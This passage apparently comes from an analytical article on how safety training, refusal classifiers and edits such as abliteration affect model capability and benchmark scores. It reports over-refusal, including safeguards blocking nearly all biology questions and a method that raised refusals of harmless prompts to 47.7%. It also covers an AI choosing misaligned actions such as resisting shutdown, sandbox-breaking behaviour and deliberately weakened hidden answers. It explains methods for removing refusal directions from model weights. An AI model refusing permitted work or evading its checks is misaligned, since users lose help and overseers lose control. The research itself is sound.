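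Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a suitable alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or two without giving the user any of what they asked for. On harmless and unclear prompts, where over-refusal occurs, the gain in the controlled comparison was small. These are OpenAI's own tests, and all the prompts concern safety, so they don't measure whether the new training affected mathematics or general knowledge.

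Safe partial answers also make the older tests harder to use. Simple word matching counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology, even when it goes on to give useful general advice. The same problem would arise with *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps a model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Refusals in 2026 models

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with their new models. In its card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

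Users of Fable 5 could still meet constant refusals in some fields, because separate classifiers screened each prompt before the model received it. The newsletter The Batch, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The model itself can have a low over-refusal rate even when the classifiers block many prompts, since it never receives the blocked ones.

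Anthropic has since loosened the filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they are, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

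### What "with fallback" means

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback". It explained the term in June when it tested Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the safeguards flagged a message, Anthropic's system could pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead. The published score therefore combines the work of two models. Fallback occurred in about 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions, although Anthropic reported it in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions.

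The label presumably has the same meaning for Opus 5.5. Not every Claude entry has it: in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, it appears beside Fable 5.1 but not beside Opus 5. The share of answers from another model may be smaller for Opus 5.5 than for Fable 5. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5 answers when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, so Opus 5 can presumably answer many biology questions that Fable can't. If Opus 5.5 has similar limits to Opus 5, fewer of its science questions would go to another model.

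### What safeguards do to a score

The effect on a benchmark depends mainly on what happens to the blocked questions. Let f be the share of questions that the safeguards block, A the accuracy the main model would have had on them, and B the accuracy of the fallback model. Then:

loss with fallback = f × (A − B)

loss if a block counts as a failure = f × A

Suppose the safeguards block 9% of the questions on a test. If the main model would have answered 60% of those questions correctly and the fallback model answers 50% correctly, the score falls by 0.9 percentage points with the fallback and by 5.4 without it.

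Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 placed second on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking, with 93.18%, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell to 94th. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as Fable 5 did on the others, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers a range of economically useful tasks, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures.

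A general index can therefore barely change while a score in one field falls sharply. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis acknowledges that questions blocked by every available service may lower scores, but considers the effect immaterial. That is reasonable for a broad average but would be badly wrong for a graduate-level science test like GPQA.

Results on longer tasks are harder to interpret because the safeguards can switch models partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much switching models reduced performance. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers who didn't search the logs could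 credit one model with another's work.

Developers sometimes publish scores with the safeguards off, which measure what the model can do rather than what customers receive. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports cybersecurity results both with and without safeguards. Without them, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests. With them, it performed about the same as Opus 4.7, so the safeguards cancelled most of the improvement.

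Fable 5 also had a restriction that would not show up in refusal counts or fallback labels. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's system card on measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models. A researcher who was not told about these measures could reasonably have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Developers and researchers objected to such hidden downgrades, and according to *AI safety controls become transparent*, Anthropic then changed how it tells users about its restrictions.

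## Whether careful editing lowers the cost

An editor can try to preserve capability by targeting a direction that contains little besides refusal, changing the weights less, protecting particular abilities, writing better training examples, or acting at an earlier stage of training. Any of these might work, but they might also weaken the edit, and even a crude edit does less damage when it is weaker.

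### Comparing edits that do the same job

The two-entry example from the explanation of abliteration shows the problem. The activation was (3, 1), the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and arithmetic depended on the first entry. Removing the whole refusal direction took the refusal signal from 2.6 to zero and cut the arithmetic entry from 3 to 1.44. A careful editor might remove only (0, 1), which leaves the first entry alone:

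x′ = (3, 1) − 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

remaining refusal signal = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8

The careful edit leaves arithmetic intact, but it also leaves 69% of the refusal signal. For a fair comparison, the crude edit should leave the same refusal signal, 1.8. It then subtracts only 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.52, 0.36), and the arithmetic entry falls by 0.48 instead of 1.56. About two thirds of the careful edit's apparent advantage came from removing less refusal.

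The editor could instead strengthen the careful edit until no refusal signal is left, by subtracting 3.25 from the second entry to get (3, −2.25). This preserves arithmetic, but the full crude edit lowered the second entry by only 2.08, so any ability that depends on that entry would be damaged more.

A matched comparison is between two edits that changed the target behaviour by the same amount. Researchers usually run each method at several strengths, plot behaviour against capability, and compare the capability scores where the behaviour is equal. Matching is unnecessary if one edit is better on both behaviour and capability, as with the two edits of Gemma 4 31B that Young compared.

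The example doesn't show whether the remaining 1.8 matters, so an editor has to count refusals to find out. The first entry may play no part in refusing and appear in the average only because the harmful prompts happened to involve it. In that case, the careful edit would have removed all of the real refusal signal.

### A cleaner refusal direction

Cristofano (2026) argues in *Surgical Refusal Ablation* that the usual refusal direction is contaminated in this way. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, its overlap was −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. Two unrelated directions in a model of that size would typically overlap by about 0.02.

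To clean the refusal direction, Cristofano listed abilities and features of style to protect, such as logic, mathematics, coding and the grammar of negative commands. Each has its own direction, calculated as the difference between average activations on two short sets of contrasting prompts. A regression estimates how much of the refusal direction these directions account for, and the edit removes only the rest from the model. In the two-entry example, protecting (1, 0) turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which has the same direction as (0, 1).

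Cristofano compared this with a standard edit on five models:

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, standard edit | Refusals, cleaned edit | KL, standard edit | KL, cleaned edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.8% | 42% | 2% | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral 3B | 95.5% | 0% | 2% | 0.097 | 0.018 |
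| Ministral 14B | 91.9% | 12% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 |

The cleaned edit was at least as effective as the standard edit at removing refusals in four models, and almost as effective in Ministral 3B. In the two smaller Qwen models, the two edits were equally effective, and the cleaned edit's KL divergence was 34 and 47 times lower. In the two largest models, the standard edit left more refusals and also changed the probabilities more. The KL figures cover only the first token after passages of Wikipedia text, so they aren't directly comparable with Young's, which come from prompts.

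For mathematics and code, Cristofano measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Fine-tuning reduces this same loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every actual token a probability of one in six has a perplexity of 6. After the cleaned edit, the change in perplexity on GSM8K problems and their solutions ranged from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 0.77. On MBPP programming tasks, perplexity fell in all five models, by 0.24 to 1.08.

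These results don't show that the cleaning protected mathematics or coding ability, because Cristofano gives no figures for the standard edit on either. Perplexity also doesn't test problem-solving. The model reads the correct solution and predicts each next token, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, avoid getting stuck in a loop or put an answer in the right form. The improvement on code is odd, since removing refusals shouldn't make a model better at Python. The edit may have made the models slightly less like chat assistants and more like base models, which are trained to continue plain text.

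It is also unclear how much of the lower divergence came from the cleaning. In the one layer of Qwen3-VL-2B for which Cristofano gives the figure, the listed concepts accounted for only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction on the first pass. Removing them leaves a direction whose cosine similarity to the original is √(1 − 0.035), or about 0.98. Such a small change seems unlikely to cut the divergence by a factor of 34 on its own. The method also adjusts the strength of the edit from layer to layer and repeats the edit using prompts that the model still refuses, and either step could have contributed. Running the standard direction through the same procedure would separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the other steps. All the results so far come from Cristofano's own tests.

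### Why a small divergence is not enough

A low first-token divergence doesn't guarantee that a model can still do mathematics. The search method that badly damaged Yi 1.5 9B in Young's 2025 comparison was designed to find edits that combine few refusals with a small divergence. The copy of DeepSeek 7B edited with this method also lost accuracy on GSM8K, though its divergence was about the same as that of Cristofano's cleaned Qwen3-VL-4B.

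If a search for edits scores only the first token of each reply, it can select an edit that barely changes how harmless replies begin but causes an error in a calculation 100 tokens later.

Cristofano's perplexity scores are better evidence of preserved ability than the KL figures, because they cover whole texts, and Young's whole-response measure predicted losses better than the first-token measure did. The cleaned copies are therefore less likely to have an undetected loss as large as Yi's, but they still could. Testing whether both sets of edited copies can solve GSM8K and MBPP problems in the ordinary way would provide the missing evidence.

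Two other ideas for gentler weight edits have the same limitation. One is norm preservation, which keeps the length of the edited quantity unchanged. The activation (3, 1) has a length of 3.16, and the crude edit shortens it to 1.8. Stretching the result back to 3.16 gives (2.53, −1.90), which still has no refusal signal and restores most of the arithmetic entry. But this moves the second entry even further from its original value of 1, and the calculation alone doesn't show whether an unusual length or an unusual direction disrupts later layers more.

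The other idea is a null-space constraint, which permits only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of protected inputs. For every protected input k:

(change in the weights) × k = 0

Cristofano takes this principle from AlphaEdit, a method for correcting individual facts in a model without disturbing others. Cristofano's method exactly protects only the concepts on a hand-made list and leaves everything else unprotected. Cristofano concedes that the list may miss some of the abilities mixed up with refusal.

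### Averaging the old and new weights

Anyone who has a model from before and after alignment training can blend the two. For each weight:

blended weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

Blending improves on weaker training only if, as the change is scaled down, the capability loss shrinks faster than the intended effect. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they blended the scores for each next token instead of the weights. At half strength, their Qwen model had 60% of the full-strength gain on Arena-Hard and 47% of the full-strength loss on GSM8K.

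In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared blended weights with other remedies for the capabilities lost in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained OpenLLaMA 3B to be helpful and harmless by having it write several answers to each prompt, then training it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

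Lin and colleagues then plotted reward against benchmark scores for each remedy at many settings, so the remedies could be compared at equal reward. The remedies included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training a small adapter, and penalizing changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the tax but gave up some reward. At equal reward, simple averaging kept more capability than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying pretraining text, a remedy similar to the one used for InstructGPT, on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as alignment data. They think replay did poorly because they could include only about 0.01% of the original pretraining text.

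They suggest that the blend is more reliable than either model because the two models solve similar tasks using partly different internal features, which seldom fail together. Averaging should work best in the early layers, which handle basics that every task needs, such as word meaning. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose.

A refined version therefore uses a different α for each of three groups of layers. Applied to Hugging Face's finished Zephyr models, it gave these results:

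| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

The blended models' win rates were within sampling error of the originals', so they were about as well aligned, and all six of their capability scores rose slightly. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups worked slightly less well than dividing them into three, probably because the extra groups let the method overfit the reward.

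The table doesn't include the models' scores before preference training, so it can't show how much of the capability loss remained. Lin and colleagues say their method doesn't fully eliminate it. The good result for plain averaging is more credible because other researchers proposed that method, whereas the refinement was Lin and colleagues' own. They didn't count refusals separately from other helpful or harmless behaviour in any of their experiments.

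### Low-rank updates

Another way to make a smaller change is to restrict its form. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. A rank-1 update changes them by adding the product of one column of 4,000 numbers and one row of 4,000, so its effect depends on only one direction in the layer's input and changes the output along only one direction. Removing a refusal direction from a weight matrix is itself a rank-1 change. The small LoRA adapters that many researchers use for fine-tuning allow updates of any chosen rank.

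Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured how many directions full fine-tuning effectively changes when it teaches refusals. In most layers of DeepSeek's distilled 14B model, the number was between 40 and 100. If one direction is enough for refusal, the rest of that change may damage reasoning without improving refusals.

Researchers trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the bare refusals of the DirectRefusal dataset, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-1 adapters. They measured safety and reasoning after every pass through the data. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and scores on AIME 2024, GPQA and two programming tests stayed close to those of the original models. The 7B model improved slightly, while other cases showed small losses,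 mainly the 14B model on AIME and programming.

Some of the loss from full fine-tuning apparently came from the model refusing harmless requests. The standard programming test supplies the start of the model's answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it made a fully fine-tuned model write code when it "would otherwise often refuse to answer". Their adapters may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model a narrower kind of refusal that didn't extend to harmless programming tasks.

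They also offer a mathematical model of when the method should work. Let r be the rank of the adapter, r₀ the rank that the new behaviour needs, and d the effective number of directions over which the old ability is spread. If C is the loss from forgetting the old ability entirely, then for r of at least r₀, and apart from a small remainder:

loss of old ability ≤ C × (r − r₀) / d

Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4. If the ability is spread over 118.5 directions, a value used in the simulations, the loss is at most 2.5% of C. At 15.5 directions the limit is 19%, and at 1.2 the limit offers no protection. The damage comes from unneeded rank because, in this model, the old ability counts as noise in the new data, and training uses any spare rank to erase the ability's strongest parts.

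This fits the Republican versions of Mistral 7B, which lost more MMLU points for each point of political shift as the adapter's rank grew from 16 to 256. It may also explain why the adapters no longer gave a good trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They suggest that following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning, but this model was also much smaller than the others.

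The proof assumes that the new behaviour and the old ability use entirely separate directions. It therefore shows how training can damage an ability unrelated to refusal, but not whether refusal and reasoning are separate in real models.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman encountered the problem from the two-entry example when they tried to improve on plain adapters. They removed the part of a rank-4 update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions in the original weights. Safety fell, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. The best scaled-up version beat the plain adapter on AIME and GPQA, and slightly on one of two programming tests, but did slightly worse on the other. They call the gains modest and inconsistent.

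The claim that LoRA nearly removes the safety tax rests on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's own tests, though other researchers invented LoRA. A run by Xie and colleagues does not support the claim. When they trained s1.1-7B on unaltered bare refusals with a rank-16 adapter, it lost no reasoning accuracy, but its safety scores did not change either. Their learning rate was a fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, which may have been too low for these examples.

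### Protecting reasoning at every training step

Sun and colleagues try to remove the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. Their method, SAVeR², rewards the model for recognizing a harmful request in its reasoning, producing nothing harmful, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice. They call these rewards verifiable, but that term usually refers to simple mechanical checks, and here GPT-4o does the grading. The model also trains on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers can be checked mechanically.

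As before, s and r are the weight changes that would most improve safety and reasoning. Whenever s · r is negative, the method removes the part of s that conflicts with r:

s′ = s − r × (s · r) / (r · r)

With s = (3, 1) and r = (−1, 2), as in the earlier example, s · r is −1 and r · r is 5. The corrected step s′ is (2.8, 1.4), and its product with r is zero. This is the same projection that abliteration uses, applied to a training step. It keeps 98% of the first-order safety gain, since s · s′ is 9.8 and s · s is 10. If s and r conflicted more sharply, the correction would keep much less of the gain.

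Sun and colleagues keep only the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety step, to avoid losing too much of that step. This makes safety training easier but weakens the guarantee for reasoning, because the method drops the problems where the safety step hurts performance most. The protection is also only approximate, since many small errors can add up over a long training run.

SAVeR² raised the average score on five capability tests by 1.5 points for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and by 0.5 for the 14B model, but lowered it by 0.7 for the 7B model. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward (PPO) made the 7B model about as safe but lowered its average by 3.4 points. After PPO, the model responded safely to 98.4% of both the plain harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and the disguised ones in WildJailbreak, compared with 99.0% and 98.4% after SAVeR².

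Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages did. The 7B model lost 6 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench, but that is within sampling error because the test set, judging from the scores, had only 166 problems. On MMLU, the 7B model gained 1.8 points and the 14B model lost 3.1. When the researchers switched off the projection meant to protect reasoning, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Neither difference is large enough to show that the projection itself helped.

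The larger drawback was that the model refused more harmless prompts. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests, and SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%. A version with extra training on harmless prompts refused 22.3%, but its average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version without the extra training, so the small capability loss was apparently measured on the model that refused nearly half of these harmless prompts.

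These results come from Sun and colleagues' tests of their own method. The method is also too expensive for the hobbyists who publish most edited models, since Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors for the full DeepSeek-R1.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector, a technique from 2025, is like the refusal direction, but for a character trait. Lambert explains that a program starts with a plain-language description of the trait, collects the model's activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the averages. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, with no retraining.

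The vector can also prevent a trait from developing during fine-tuning. Suppose a model would have to move by 2 along a "flattery" direction to fit its training examples. If the trainer adds 2 along that direction throughout training, the model already fits the examples in that respect, so training doesn't change the weights to produce the shift. After training, the trainer removes the vector, and the model is no more flattering than it was before. If the trainer had added only 1.5, training would have changed the weights to produce the remaining 0.5.

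This method could help with a partisan fine-tune. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers made it give extreme replies about social groups, and a vector for extremity might absorb that side effect while the model learned the economic views. This would work only if the directions for extremity and for those views were distinct enough. Otherwise the vector would also absorb part of the intended views, as in the two-entry example.

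Lambert describes the mechanism but gives no capability scores, so we don't know how much it reduces knowledge or reasoning. Using the vector only in training should at least avoid the kind of damage O'Brien and colleagues caused by steering Phi-3 Mini while it ran.

### Examples in the model's own words

The best-matched evidence that better training data lowers the cost comes from Xie and colleagues, who had s1.1-7B rephrase the safety examples before training it on them. With the R1-ACT dataset, rephrasing recovered more than half of the lost reasoning accuracy. A weaker change in behaviour can't explain this recovery, because the models trained on the original and rephrased examples had identical scores on three safety tests (97.0%, 98.1% and 100%).

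Rephrasing also made training on DirectRefusal's bare refusals less effective against disguised requests. The share of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. With the larger s1.1-32B, the share fell from 91.6% to 82.0%. That model's average reasoning score rose from 47.0% to 60.1%, still 8.3 points below the original model's. Both safety losses are too large to be sampling error. Some of the recovery in reasoning may therefore have come from the training changing the models' behaviour less.

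Xie and colleagues also varied how many of 600 training examples were rephrased. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rephrased to 66.4% with all rephrased, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like the original model's. But in another of their experiments, a model trained on 600 unaltered examples scored 16.4%, which is 12.6 points below the 29.0% result, although the condition appears to be the same. Differences that large between single runs make the study's smaller gains, such as the one with STAR-1, hard to trust.

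Rephrasing takes few resources and needs no special training method. The rephrased text still needs checking, because the model sometimes never stopped reasoning or commented on the task instead of doing it. In those cases the researchers used the original text. *ThinkSafe* and Microsoft's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 on its own answers separately support the approach, but neither provides the same matched comparison.

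Training s1.1-7B on only ten examples was enough to make it refuse harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse many harmless ones. The original model answered all the safe prompts in XSTest. After training on ten examples, it answered 51.8% of them when the examples came from DirectRefusal, 43.8% when they came from R1-ACT and 30.2% when they came from STAR-1. With the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests with helpful answers, it answered 81.2%. Because the ten examples were all harmful requests, the model learned to treat the examples' fixed wording as a cue to refuse.

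### Starting before post-training

The earliest intervention changes the text a model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on the ordinary mixture. For another, synthetic articles, stories and lectures made up about 1% of the text. In these, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, for example by accepting a shutdown.

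The test offered two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. On questions whose scenarios resembled the synthetic text, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added text chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching synthetic text, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%.

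The advantage survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. This comparison of early and late methods isn't quite fair, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as dangerous requests, while the pretraining text dealt with deception and power-seeking, which the test measures.

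Tice and colleagues also tried adding a tenth as much synthetic text late in training, either in the last 9% of base-model training or in an extra stage at the very end. These are the capability scores after post-training, in percent:

| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA (everyday physics) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| AI text removed | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 48 |
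| Good-AI text throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Good-AI text in the last 9% | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Good-AI text at the very end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Adding the text at the very end reduced misaligned choices nearly as much as adding it throughout (to 15.2%, compared with 13.2%), and the average capability loss was about half as large. Both late versions still lost 6 points on MMLU, far more than sampling error allows, although Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely consistent. Adding the text throughout instead lowered scores on ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points each.

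A single training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the researchers couldn't repeat runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The model without AI text gives a rough idea, because it lost 5 points on CUTE, a test of spelling and characters that has little to do with AI. Some of the losses in the table, and some of the differences between early and late insertion, could also be due to chance. The tests are the team's own, on models they describe as well behind the frontier.

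The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, though the team had hoped it might. Tice and colleagues regard late remedies, such as steering a model's activations during training, as the best available for that problem.

Adding text before post-training might work better for changing political leanings than for changing refusals, because Ceron and colleagues found that leanings already exist in the base model. Tice and colleagues didn't test this. To try it, an outsider would need the base model's weights, several hundred million words of suitable text, and the means to repeat the post-training that turns the result into an assistant.
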